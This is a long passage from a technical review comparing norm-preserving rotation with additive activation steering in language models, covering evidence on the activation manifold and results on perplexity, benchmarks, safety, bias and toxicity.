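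How unnatural the longer norm is after plain addition depends partly on how much norms ordinarily vary between tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva measured this variation at a layer three quarters of the way through each model. For generated tokens, the standard deviation was 12.5% of the average norm in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 11% in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and 21% in Gemma 2 9B. For the last token of a prompt, Gemma's figure ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers.

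If a generated token's activation starts with an average norm and a concept score of 0.1, raising the score to 0.3 without fixing the norm lengthens the activation by 4%, or about a third of a standard deviation in Llama. Raising the score to 0.67 lengthens it by 34%, which is 2.7 standard deviations in Llama but only 1.6 in Gemma. Fixing the norm therefore makes little difference at low strengths. It makes a real difference at high strengths, where it also reduces the activation's remaining content the most.

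### One constraint among thousands

An activation in Qwen2-7B has 3,584 entries. Fixing its norm restricts it to a sphere that still has 3,583 dimensions. Suppose all natural activations at some layer lay in a flat subspace with 64 dimensions, the number Wurgaft and colleagues keep before they fit a curve. For a random point on the sphere, the projection onto that subspace would typically have only 13% of the point's norm (√(64/3584)), and the point's distance from the subspace would be 99% of its norm. The real manifold may have many more dimensions than 64, but most points on the sphere would still be unnatural unless it had thousands.

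The word "manifold" can obscure the difference between preserving an activation's norm and keeping it on the activation manifold. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* describes Householder steering as a single step on a "hyperspherical manifold", meaning the whole sphere. Any norm-preserving method stays on that sphere by definition, but the activation manifold is a much smaller set.

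A steered activation starts at a natural one and is still nearby after a small turn, so it is not a random point. Keeping the norm can help it stay close. In the worked example, plain addition moves the activation by 8 units, while rescaling the result to the original norm leaves it 6.2 units from where it started.

Keeping the original norm also doesn't minimize the distance to the original activation. The closest vector in the steered direction has a norm of 8.05 and lies 5.9 units from the original. The dimension argument shows that a natural norm is very weak evidence of a natural activation, but it doesn't prove that norm-preserving steering produces unnatural activations.

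### A circle away from the origin

A norm-preserving method can fail even when every natural activation has the same norm. Suppose, for example, that a concept's values lie on a circle of radius 1 centred at (5, 0, 0) in the plane x = 5. Every point on this circle has norm √26, or about 5.10.

A straight line from (5, 1, 0) to the opposite point on the circle, (5, −1, 0), passes halfway through (5, 0, 0), which is a distance of 1 from every point on the circle. Its norm is 5, and restoring the norm to 5.10 gives (5.10, 0, 0), which is 1.005 from the circle, slightly farther than before. Moving along the sphere doesn't help, because the shortest route between the two points also passes through (5.10, 0, 0). The natural route follows the small circle and is longer.

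Next, shift the circle within its own plane so its centre is (5, 3, 0). The norms of natural activations now range from 5.39 at (5, 2, 0) to 6.40 at (5, 4, 0), so moving along the circle from the first point to the second raises the norm by 19%. A norm-preserving method that starts at (5, 2, 0) can't reach any other natural activation, because no other point on the circle has the same norm. From (5, 3, 1), it can reach only the mirror image, (5, 3, −1).

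How much this matters in practice depends on whether natural changes in a concept come with changes in norm. Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes to detect truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment from the whole activation, from its direction alone and from its norm alone, using seven models and four datasets. For truthfulness in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy was 81.6% with the whole activation, 81.1% with direction alone and 53.8% with norm alone. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the norm-only probes scored between 45% and 58%, where guessing would give about 50%.

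So for these concepts, examples with and without the concept have about the same average norm, and keeping the norm doesn't rule out the natural change. This is good evidence for treating these concepts as directions, but little evidence about concepts with more than two values, such as weekdays or positions, where natural activations may follow a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues found one such curve that folds back on itself, so two activations can lie close together in the space even when they represent values that are far apart.

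### Perturbations of equal size

Changes of the same size affect the model by different amounts depending on their direction, so size is not what matters most. In 2024 Wes Gurnee showed this in GPT-2 Small using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that reconstruct an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, ideally one for each concept. The reconstruction always differs a little from the original. Gurnee replaced activations with their reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The reconstructions also tend to be shorter than the originals, but this did not account for the difference.

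Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argued in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the random points were a poor comparison, because Gurnee drew the random errors equally from all directions, while natural activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If they are right, Gurnee's result is weaker evidence that autoencoders push activations off the manifold in a particularly harmful way. Lee and Heimersheim instead generated pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural activations, and used the difference between the vectors in each pair as the direction of the error.

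On about 2 million tokens of web text, random errors in these more natural directions changed the output more than equally long errors in arbitrary directions. Differences between pairs of real activations had nearly the same effect as differences between pairs of generated activations. Compared with the random errors in the more natural directions, the autoencoder errors mostly stopped looking unusual. At layer 6 the two kinds of error had nearly the same effect, although the match varied considerably between layers.

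This result complicates the link between unnatural activations and damage. An error in an arbitrary direction probably moves an activation further off the manifold than an equally long error in a direction where natural activations vary a lot, yet it did less damage. This is probably because later layers are largely insensitive to directions in which natural activations vary little, but respond to those that normally carry information. A small change in the output therefore doesn't prove that an activation is natural, and a large change may only mean that the intervention altered something the model uses.

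#### Fixing the norm and the concept score together

In both of those experiments the size of the error was fixed, while the activation's own norm could still change. Aparin and Gaintseva ran a stricter test that kept both the norm and the concept score constant. They steered an activation to a target score and then turned only its remaining content by an angle δ towards another direction q:

h′ = ‖h‖ (γv + √(1 − γ²)(u cos δ + q sin δ))

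Here q is perpendicular to both v and u. At δ = 0 this is ordinary movement along the sphere. Turning by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, raised perplexity by 5–6%. Turning by 0.2 radians raised it by 22–23% and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by just over one percentage point.

The choice of q also mattered. At 0.2 radians, random directions raised perplexity by 15–21%, while directions in which the remaining content normally varies a lot raised it by 32–43%. The averages for each type of direction come from only two combinations of model and dataset, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they agree with what Lee and Heimersheim found in GPT-2.

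Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the shortest route along the sphere is also the relevant one for the model. Their test supports only the narrower claim that, among activations with the same norm and concept score, keeping the rest of the original content is better than replacing part of it. That would be true whether or not the activation at δ = 0 was on the manifold.

Vu and Nguyen's control experiment mainly shows that models tolerate very small changes. They rotated activations in a random plane and saw little or no effect on refusals in five of six models. A random plane in a space of 3,584 dimensions contains only about 2% of an activation's length, so even a half turn there moves the activation by less than 5% of its norm.

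Rotating activations can preserve their norm and still seriously damage a model's output. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation to the target angle in the plane they chose for refusal, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B often produced incoherent text, and Qwen sometimes refused in Chinese although the prompts were in English. They suggest that other features share the plane with refusal in small models. Rotating only the activations that leaned towards refusal also preserved the norm, but kept the text much more coherent.

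#### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for each of two prompts, then moved in a straight line from one of these natural activations to the other. At 50 points along the line, they measured how far the model's final activation had moved from its starting value.

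For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" as its last word, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again until the end. For two similar prompts, one about a cloud of mist and the other about a cloud of dust, it changed at a fairly steady rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activations fall into large stable regions, within which the model gives much the same output, and that similar prompts tend to share a region.

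They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while untrained models showed almost none. Results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Janiak and colleagues also suggest that natural activations lie near a sphere and that most points on a straight line between two of them stay near it. The second claim holds only if the two activations already point in similar directions. If they have equal norms and a cosine of 0.8 between them, the midpoint has 95% of their norm. If they are at a right angle, the midpoint has only 71% of their norm, and even a point a fifth of the way along the line has only 82%.

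If any of the unrelated pairs were close to a right angle, some of these interpolated activations had clearly unnatural norms. The flat stretches suggest that the model can tolerate such activations, at least in its output. A stable region is probably much thicker than the activation manifold, so an activation can be off-manifold and still lead to a normal output. The boundary between two regions also has no obvious connection with the norm, and a norm-preserving rotation could cross it as abruptly as addition does.

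A model's output can stay stable while its internal computation changes. The blocks in these models contain gates, numbers that control how much of a signal passes through. In Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign between two dissimilar prompts, although the output appeared to cross only one boundary. A steered activation could therefore stay in a region with normal output while passing through a different set of gates.

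*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2 (2024)* used a similar method to study what makes an artificial activation behave like a natural one. It moved real activations towards various targets and recorded where along the way the output changed fastest. Moving towards an autoencoder's reconstruction of a natural activation had almost the same effect as moving towards the natural activation itself, though the model was slightly less sensitive to the reconstruction.

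Synthetic activations assembled from the autoencoder's features behaved less naturally, mostly because of the rules for choosing which features to combine. The autoencoder's errors contributed little. This suggests that an activation can combine natural parts in an unnatural way. Steering can create the same problem when it adds a concept to a text where that concept would not normally appear, and a correct norm does not prevent this.

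### No direct measurement yet

None of these experiments measured how far steered activations lie from natural ones, and there appears to be no published measurement of that distance for norm-preserving methods. Xu and colleagues assume that stronger steering moves activations further off the manifold. In their picture, additive steering moves an activation along a straight line that can meet the manifold again on either side of the original activation, so some additions might land exactly on it.

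You et al. come closer with an analysis of effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of activations occupies. They report that Spherical Steering gains more accuracy than addition for a given loss of effective rank, and describe this as preserving the manifold. A collapse into a few dimensions would be a bad sign, but a stable effective rank doesn't show that activations stayed on the manifold. Applying the same large rotation to every natural activation would preserve the set's effective rank, all the norms and all the distances between activations, yet could move the whole set off the manifold.

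*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra? (2026)* provides visual rather than numerical evidence. It plots activations before and after a norm-preserving method for making models safer, along the directions in which they vary most. Activations for harmful prompts visibly rotate, while those for harmless prompts stay near their starting points. A comparable additive method also leaves harmless activations mostly in place, but moves the harmful ones differently. Such a plot shows only a few of the thousands of dimensions, so an activation could move far in the others and appear not to have moved.

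*The Halt Vector (2026)* takes a more useful approach. It trains small additions to a model, called adapters, to reproduce the effect of a steering vector, and measures how far each adapter moves activations off-axis, meaning in directions other than the steering direction. It also counts the tokens whose activations move further than the 99th percentile of the original model's own off-axis range. Adapters with more off-axis drift tended to damage the model's behaviour more.

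If this measure were applied to steering itself, plain addition would score better than norm-preserving steering, at least at the layer of the intervention. Addition moves an activation only along the steering direction, so its off-axis drift at that layer is zero. In the worked example, keeping the norm shortens the off-axis component from 9.95 to 7.42, a drift of 2.53.

The Mahalanobis distance could give a different answer, because it also counts movement along the concept direction. Suppose the original activation in the worked example is typical for its layer, and consider only its component along the concept direction and its remaining content, with no correlation between the two. Plain addition moves the activation 8 units along the concept direction, while keeping the norm moves it 5.71 units along that direction and 2.53 along the remaining content. By this measure, the fixed-norm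 activation is closer to natural ones unless natural activations vary more than 2.2 times as much along the concept direction as along the remaining content. That ratio could be estimated from recorded activations for a given model, layer and concept.

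## Do norm-preserving interventions work better than addition?

Norm-preserving methods have beaten additive steering in several published comparisons, but in most of them the methods differed in more than whether they preserved the norm. In the one study that gave both kinds of method the same concept score on every token, preserving the norm made little difference at low steering strengths and did considerable damage at high ones.

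### Rotation against tuned baselines

Spherical Steering, a method by You and colleagues that moves each activation along the sphere towards the concept direction, clearly beat additive methods on several tests. They evaluated it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each benchmark, they computed the concept direction from correct and incorrect answers to separate training questions, then checked which answer the steered model assigned the highest probability.

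On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, accuracy rose from 34.2% without steering to 50.0%, while the best competing method reached 38.5%. On COPA, where the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, it rose from 83% to 95%, against 84% for the best competitor, though the test had only 100 questions. On StoryCloze, where the model picks the sensible ending to a short story, it rose from 74.7% to 89.1%, against 79.0%. On the other three benchmarks, the lead over the best competitor was about one point or less.

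You et al. also had two judge models rate free-form answers to TruthfulQA, and multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. In Llama, this product rose from 48.2% to 54.6% with rotation and to 49.7% with addition to the residual stream. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, rotation raised it from 74.4% to 77.8%, while addition lowered it to 68.0%. With addition, 99% of Qwen's answers were truthful but only 69% were informative. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, so the additive vector may have made Qwen follow that instruction more often.

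The additive methods were fairly weak baselines. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen's multiple-choice accuracy to 43.3%, compared with about 40.2% for each additive method and 48.7% for rotation.

Rotation can also ruin a model's answers. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, You and colleagues steered layer 24 and varied a cap on the share of the angle that an activation could cover. As the cap rose from 0.4 to 1, multiple-choice accuracy climbed from 32.4% to 46.2%, but the share of informative answers fell from 97% to 12%. The product of truthfulness and informativeness peaked at 54.3% and then dropped to 11.4%, below the unsteered model's 36.2%, even though every steered activation had its natural norm. Multiple-choice accuracy was highest where free-form answers were worst, so a gain in it can't show that a model still writes usefully.

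The number of layers steered also matters a lot. When You and colleagues steered two layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of one, the free-form score rose from 52.2% to 73.9%, a bigger change than any difference between rotation and addition in the study. Multiple-choice accuracy rose by only about two points. Because they tuned each method separately, their main results compare complete setups, including the choice of layers and strengths.

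One of their tests comes closer to isolating the steering function. They turned off the gate that adjusts strength for each token, applied rotation and addition at the same layer, and compared them at equal losses of effective rank . At a loss of about 50, rotation gave 8–10% higher multiple-choice accuracy. (The appendix gives the gate threshold as 0.999, which would block nearly all steering under the method's own formula, so −0.999 is presumably what they used.)

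Equal rank loss is a rough substitute for equal concept score. If all activations had the same norm and started perpendicular to the concept direction, rotating them to a given score would produce a scaled copy of what addition produces at that score, so both sets would lose the same effective rank. The match gets worse as the norms vary more. The comparison at equal rank loss is probably the best evidence that rotation can have a real advantage in multiple-choice accuracy, but it doesn't show that the fixed norm causes the advantage.

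### An additive version of the same method

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* compares rotation and addition within one method, CAM-Steer, which protects models against harmful prompts. CAM-Steer estimates how much an activation resembles activations for seven categories of harm and combines the relevant safety directions. It then rotates the activation of the last prompt token by an angle that grows with the estimated risk. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the model's responses to 1,400 harmful prompts were safe.

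The additive version uses the same θ and the same direction d, a vector of length one perpendicular to the activation:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ sin θ · d

With this change, the share of safe responses fell from 93.8% to 87.4% in Qwen3-8B, from 92.7% to 83.6% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and from 97.5% to 95.9% in Gemma 2 9B. The paper presents these drops as evidence for rotation itself.

However, the formula also weakens the steering. It turns the activation by arctan(sin θ), which is always less than θ and never more than 45 degrees. In Qwen, CAM-Steer allows turns of up to 150 degrees for six of the seven categories. Where rotation would turn an activation by 150 degrees, the additive version turns it by only 27. It turns an activation with an assigned angle of 90 degrees by 45, so the prompts that look most dangerous can get a weaker push than moderately dangerous ones.

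Two more controls help separate the effect of norm from that of strength. One rescales the sum to the original norm. The other lengthens the added vector to 2‖h‖ sin(θ/2), the straight-line distance that rotation would move the activation, and lets the norm grow. The table gives the resulting turn for the 150-degree limit in Qwen and for a 37.5-degree limit in Llama, where the limits ranged from 22.5 to 45 degrees.

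| Version | Turn in Qwen | Safe responses, Qwen | Turn in Llama | Safe responses, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0° | 86.4% | 0° | 72.4% |
| Addition | 27° | 87.4% | 31° | 83.6% |
| Addition, then rescaling | 27° | 88.0% | 31° | 85.9% |
| Longer addition | 63° | 92.2% | 33° | 90.4% |
| Rotation | 150° | 93.8% | 37.5° | 92.7% |

Rescaling changes only the norm, and it improved the result by 0.6 points in Qwen, 2.3 in Llama and 0.8 in Gemma. Lengthening the added vector without fixing the norm closed about three quarters of the gap between addition and rotation in all three models. This held in Qwen even though the longest vector more than doubles the activation's norm. Most of rotation's advantage there seems to come from turning activations further.

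The Llama results are harder to explain. The longer vector exceeds the original by at most 8% and turns the activation only a degree or two further, yet safe responses rose by 6.8 points. Either Llama's behaviour changes very sharply in this range or the runs differed in some other way. The study also tuned its angle limits for rotation and did not retune them for addition, which puts every additive version at a disadvantage.

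Dang and Ngo likewise report that Selective Steering performs much worse without either norm preservation or its selection of layers.

Addition does slightly better in a comparison of the geometry of the steering vectors rather than the quality of the output. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-9B towards 20 human values, which a theory from psychology arranges in a circle with compatible values side by side. They measured the average change that each method made to the activations for each value, then checked whether similar values produced similar changes. The correlation with the theory was 0.46 for addition and 0.40 for Spherical Steering in the base model, and 0.24 and 0.20 in the instruction-tuned model. These differences are small, but they give no sign that rotation captures the values better.

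### The same concept score with and without a fixed norm

Aparin and Gaintseva designed their study to separate the effect of norm from that of direction. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for positive sentiment, and CivilComments for toxicity. They steered every token at one layer, three quarters of the way through each model. All methods used the same concept direction for a given model, dataset and data split.

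They compared six steering functions, which differ in whether they keep the norm and in what they hold constant across tokens.

| Steering function | Norm | Same for every token |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | changes | added vector |
| Rescaled addition | fixed | vector added before rescaling |
| Score-matched addition | changes | final concept score |
| Spherical steering | fixed | final concept score |
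| Fixed-angle rotation | fixed | angle of the turn |
| Scaled spherical steering | multiplied by a chosen factor | final concept score |

The target concept scores were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For the functions that don't set a score for each token, Aparin and Gaintseva searched for the setting that gave the target score on average. They measured damage by perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages, relative to the unsteered model, and by accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

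The study used only one random seed and two data splits, so small differences between methods deserve little weight. It also tested only one layer per model, one way of computing the concept direction, and concepts with two opposite values. The best norm could differ at an earlier layer or for a more complex concept.

#### Two assumptions behind rotation

Before comparing methods, they tested two assumptions behind norm-preserving steering: that natural activations lie near a sphere, and that concepts depend on direction alone.

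The first holds only loosely, and how loosely depends on the architecture. For the last token of a prompt, the standard deviation of the norm was between 4% and 15% of its average in the Llama and Qwen models, depending on the text, and much larger in Gemma. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute Gemma's wider spread to its extra normalisation layers. In every model, norms were most alike after the last block. When all prompt tokens were pooled, the standard deviation was 140% of the average in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 479% in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, because first tokens have very large norms. Training also affects the spread. For generated tokens, the standard deviation was 12.5% of the average in the instruction-tuned Llama but 90% in its base version. In a blog post about the study, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) conclude that the evidence does not support a spherical manifold.

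The second assumption has much stronger support. In their probe tests, described earlier, removing the norm changed accuracy by less than one point in all 28 cases, even in Gemma, where norms vary most. Gemma's probes were weak in general, though. They detected sentiment in SST-2 with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 92.5% in Llama. You and colleagues reached the same conclusion more simply, by finding that average norms for truthful and false answers in Llama differed by less than 1% at every layer.

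If the norm carries no information about a concept, steering doesn't need to change it. But that doesn't mean steering should keep the norm fixed, because the norm can affect the rest of the computation without representing the concept.

#### Equal scores on every token

Spherical steering and score-matched addition give each token the same direction, so they differ only in norm. They produced similar results at low target scores, but at high target scores spherical steering raised perplexity much more and reduced MMLU accuracy more than addition did. Their effects on the steered behaviour at high scores were similar on average.

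Aparin and Gaintseva say in the blog post that spherical steering did better than addition on the steering tasks at small concept scores. Preserving the norm can hardly be the reason, because score-matched addition barely changes the norm at those scores. For an activation that starts perpendicular to the concept, it increases the norm by only 0.5% at a target score of 0.1 and 5% at 0.3. With only one seed, a small advantage at these scores could easily be chance.

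Aparin and Gaintseva tested the effect of the norm more directly with scaled spherical steering. They kept each token's direction fixed and multiplied its norm by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2, where a factor of 1 gives ordinary spherical steering. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over the runs.

| Target concept score | Norm × 0.9 | Norm × 1 | Norm × 1.1 | Norm × 1.2 |
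|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At a score of 0.7, increasing the norm by 20% reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and gave the lowest perplexity of the four settings in all 70 runs. The damage was greater in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, but increasing the norm still reduced perplexity from 453 to 282 times its normal value.

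Even the best setting at this score left average perplexity 83.5 times higher than normal, so the text was probably unusable. Strong steering also brought little benefit. With the norm unchanged, the average gain on the steering tasks was 6.0 percentage points at a score of 0.3, 6.7 at 0.5 and 3.5 at 0.7. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 added only 0.7 points and made perplexity nearly five times higher. The choice of norm made little difference in the range where steering was most useful.

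Changing the norm had a much smaller effect on the steering tasks, where results differed by at most 2.5 points across the four settings. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that direction controls the concept while the norm controls stability. This is broadly right, but 2.5 points is not negligible compared with the gains themselves. At 0.7, the gain was 2.3 points with the shortest activations and 4.8 with the longest.

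#### Why rescaling sometimes hardly matters

Plain addition and rescaled addition also give each token the same direction and differ only in norm, but Aparin and Gaintseva found that the two methods had similar task scores and perplexity at every strength. The blog post says that rescaling lowered text quality, so the effect may have the same sign as in the score-matched comparison, but it was much smaller.

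The paper's explanation is that the two methods produce the same direction. This explanation is incomplete, because spherical steering and score-matched addition also share a direction, yet their perplexities differed sharply.

One possible reason is that plain addition steered the Wikipedia passages less strongly than intended. Aparin and Gaintseva chose its coefficient to reach the target score on average for their evaluation activations. If those activations came from the concept datasets, the same coefficient could produce a lower score on Wikipedia text, where activations may have different norms. Score-matched methods reach the target on every token of any text. Since perplexity rises steeply with the score, even a modest shortfall would put plain and rescaled addition in the range of scores where the norm matters little.

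Another explanation involves the first token, whose activation is typically very long. Adding a fixed vector barely turns this activation, whereas a method with a target score turns it as far as any other. Turning it that far could break the attention sink, so that later tokens take in disruptive content from it instead of almost nothing. A longer activation would dilute this content. Plain addition would leave the sink intact, so there would be much less to dilute.

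This would also account for a result that the norm cannot explain. Fixed-angle rotation and rescaled addition both keep the norm, and Aparin and Gaintseva matched them for average concept score, but fixed-angle rotation caused much higher perplexity at large scores. They attribute this to scores varying between tokens, and first tokens would be an extreme case. You and colleagues describe steering only the current token at each step of generation, which would leave the first prompt token unsteered. In Qwen, free-form quality held up until ungated rotation covered more than 0.6 of the angle, which is a score of about 0.81 for an activation that starts perpendicular to the concept. The two studies measured quality differently, so this is only weak evidence. Repeating the perplexity test without steering the first token would test this explanation.

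### Why a longer activation does less damage

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's norm reflects its "representational capacity". On this view, a strong concept component in a vector of fixed length leaves too little room for the rest of the context, while a longer vector has room for both.

Any such extra room makes no difference to the next block, because it receives exactly the same input whether the experimenter multiplies the norm by 1 or by 1.2. By the earlier scaling argument, a longer vector only reduces the relative weight of everything that later blocks add.

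A larger norm could help protect the content of a strongly steered activation other than the concept itself. If the activation starts perpendicular to the concept, spherical steering to a score of 0.7 shrinks this other content to 71% of its original length. Later additions of the usual size are then 1.4 times as large relative to that content as they would be without steering. Multiplying the steered activation's norm by 1.2 reduces this factor to about 1.17, and score-matched addition reduces it to 1.

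To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could keep the norm at its original value and divide everything that later blocks add to the steered tokens by 1.2. This should not reduce perplexity if a longer vector helps because it can hold more, but it should reduce perplexity as much as the longer vector does if the benefit comes from later additions carrying less weight. For a model that normalises before each block and again at the end, the result follows from algebra. Both interventions produce identical outputs, apart from rounding and the tiny constant that normalisation layers add for numerical safety, so "capacity" can only mean the activation's weight relative to later additions.

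It is still unclear which of those additions cause the damage. Later blocks might add much the same vectors as usual and overwrite the weakened content, or they might react to an unnatural direction by adding something harmful. An experimenter could record what each block adds with and without steering, treat the difference as the block's reaction, and divide either the usual part or the reaction by 1.2. Lower perplexity after weakening the usual part would support the first explanation, and lower perplexity after weakening the reaction would support the second.

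The results at low strength suggest that steering also works partly through later blocks' reactions. At a score of 0.1, the average gain on the steering tasks was 2.0 points with the norm multiplied by 0.9 and 0.8 points with it multiplied by 1.2. A shorter activation gives more weight to what later blocks add, which may help them turn a slight change of direction into a change in behaviour. The differences are small and need replication, but they fit the scaling explanation better than the idea that a larger norm provides more room.

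### Fixed norm or adaptation to each token?

Rotation looks very good in one study and very harmful in another. Which tokens each study steered, and how far, is a more important difference than the choice of layer. You et al. ran their strength test on TruthfulQA at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, and Aparin and Gaintseva included the same dataset, model and layer, so the choice of layer can't easily explain the conflicting results.

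The gate in Spherical Steering can treat tokens with similar concept scores very differently. Suppose the gate threshold is −0.05, as in the strength test, and the maximum share of the angle is 0.6. Suppose also that κ, which controls how sharply the gate responds, is 20, as You and colleagues suggest. An activation with a concept score of −0.05 then ends at about 0.65, while one that starts at 0.05 stays where it is. The gate therefore leads to very strong steering for some tokens and none for many others. Spherical steering in Aparin and Gaintseva's study has no such gate and moves every token to the target.

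You et al. tested rotation with and without the gate on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Rotation without the gate still beat the additive methods on multiple-choice questions, so the gate doesn't account for all of the advantage. The gate mattered much more for free-form answers. Their quality stayed stable with it even at the maximum strength, but fell sharply without it once rotation covered more than 0.6 of the angle. Both versions kept the norm fixed, so the gate must have prevented the damage.

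CAM-Steer also depends heavily on adapting to each prompt. Replacing its risk-dependent angle with a fixed one for every prompt that triggered steering lowered the share of safe responses by 4.8 points in Qwen and 4.6 in Llama. Those losses are about eight times the gain from restoring the norm after addition in Qwen, and twice that gain in Llama. Plain addition to every prompt made Llama respond safely to 87.1% of harmful prompts, but it scored only 85% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 96% with CAM-Steer. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* attributes this difference to CAM-Steer's adaptive steering, which was triggered by fewer than 4% of ordinary inputs in Llama.

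A gate does not require a fixed norm. An experimenter could use the gate from Spherical Steering to choose a final direction for each token, then reach that direction either by rotation or by addition without rescaling. Running both versions with and without the gate, at the same layers and on the same tokens, would show how much of the published advantage comes from preserving the norm. For the tokens that the gate moves from −0.05 to 0.65, addition would increase the norm by about 31%. The results at high concept scores suggest that this increase would do less harm than keeping the norm fixed.

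## What happens if steering matches the statistics of natural activations instead of their norm?

A steering function could match the mean and covariance of the activations a model produces when a concept is present, instead of preserving each activation's norm. To match only the mean, the smallest change is plain addition of the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept, using a coefficient of 1.

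### The smallest change that matches the target

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, study affine steering functions, which multiply an activation by a matrix W and then add a fixed vector b. The functions change only activations without the concept. Among those that give the changed activations the mean μ₊ of activations with the concept, Singh and colleagues look for the one that moves activations least:

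minimise E‖s(h) − h‖² subject to E[s(h)] = μ₊

Here s(h) = Wh + b, and E is the average over activations without the concept, whose own mean is μ₋. In the solution W is the identity matrix, which leaves

s(h) = h + (μ₊ − μ₋)

Adding μ₊ − μ₋ to every activation matches the mean with the least movement, because the shifts must average μ₊ − μ₋, and vectors with a given average have the smallest mean squared length when they are all equal. This argument doesn't depend on the form Wh + b, so a curved or input-dependent function couldn't match the mean with less movement either.

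Adding one vector to every activation moves the whole set without changing its spread. If the covariance must also match, the solution becomes

W = Σ₋^(−½) (Σ₋^½ Σ₊ Σ₋^½)^½ Σ₋^(−½), b = μ₊ − Wμ₋

where Σ₋ and Σ₊ are the covariance matrices without and with the concept. If both sets of activations were Gaussian, this function would also be the optimal-transport map, which turns one distribution into the other with the least squared movement.

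In two dimensions with uncorrelated coordinates, W multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of the standard deviations with and without the concept. Suppose activations without the concept have mean (2, 10) and standard deviations of 1 and 4, while those with it have mean (6, 10) and standard deviations of 2 and 2. Mean matching adds (4, 0), so the activation (3, 14) moves to (7, 14). Covariance matching also doubles the activation's deviation from the mean in the first coordinate and halves it in the second, which gives (8, 12). The activation is one standard deviation above the mean in both coordinates before and after covariance matching.

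In this example, the root-mean-square norm also changes, from 11 without the concept to 12 with it. Matching both the mean and covariance gives exactly 12, matching only the mean gives 12.4, and a norm-preserving method would stay at 11. Matching the mean and covariance therefore reproduces the root-mean-square norm, though the norms of individual activations can still change. It also moves activations farther, by a root-mean-square distance of 4.6 units compared with 4 for mean matching.

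### Results for bias and toxicity

Singh and colleagues first tested mean matching and covariance matching on a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a language model's activations for a short biography. They moved the activations for men's biographies towards those for women's, then trained the classifier and measured how much its hit rate differed between men and women. With Llama 2 7B, the typical gap was 0.143 without steering, 0.139 after mean matching and 0.085 after covariance matching, while accuracy stayed between 78% and 80%. With GPT-2, mean matching achieved most of the reduction, lowering the gap from 0.168 to 0.094, and covariance matching lowered it to 0.070.

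In another test, GPT-2 Large continued 10,000 harmless prompts. At each step, Singh and colleagues changed the last layer's activation if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. Mean matching reduced the share of toxic continuations from 25% to 16%, and covariance matching reduced it to 9%. Perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with mean matching and to 30.7 with covariance matching, so covariance matching produced less natural text by this measure even though it matched more of the natural statistics. But it also reduced toxicity more, so a fair comparison would need mean matching with a coefficient large enough to reach 9%.

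Several specialised methods reduced toxicity further, some with lower perplexity than either function. Singh and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they estimated the means and covariances from the last token of each sentence but applied the functions at every generated token. They also steered the last layer, so the experiment can't show how later layers would process activations with matched statistics.

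### Going past the target mean

In the theory, the coefficient α in h + α(μ₊ − μ₋) has a natural unit, the distance between the class means. At α = 1 the steered activations have the target mean, and at α = 3 their mean overshoots it by twice that distance. In the two-dimensional example, the mean at α = 3 would be (14, 10), four standard deviations beyond the target.

At α = 1, preserving the norm makes little difference if the classes lie close together. In the vision-language model discussed earlier, the difference between class means was about 0.14 times the activation norm. Adding this difference once to a perpendicular activation lengthens the activation by 1%, and adding it three times lengthens it by 8%. In the models that Aparin and Gaintseva steered, preserving the norm did real harm at target scores of 0.5 and 0.7. If the ratio were similar in those models, reaching these scores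 would mean adding the difference about four and seven times. Most of the argument about norms would then concern activations far outside the target class.

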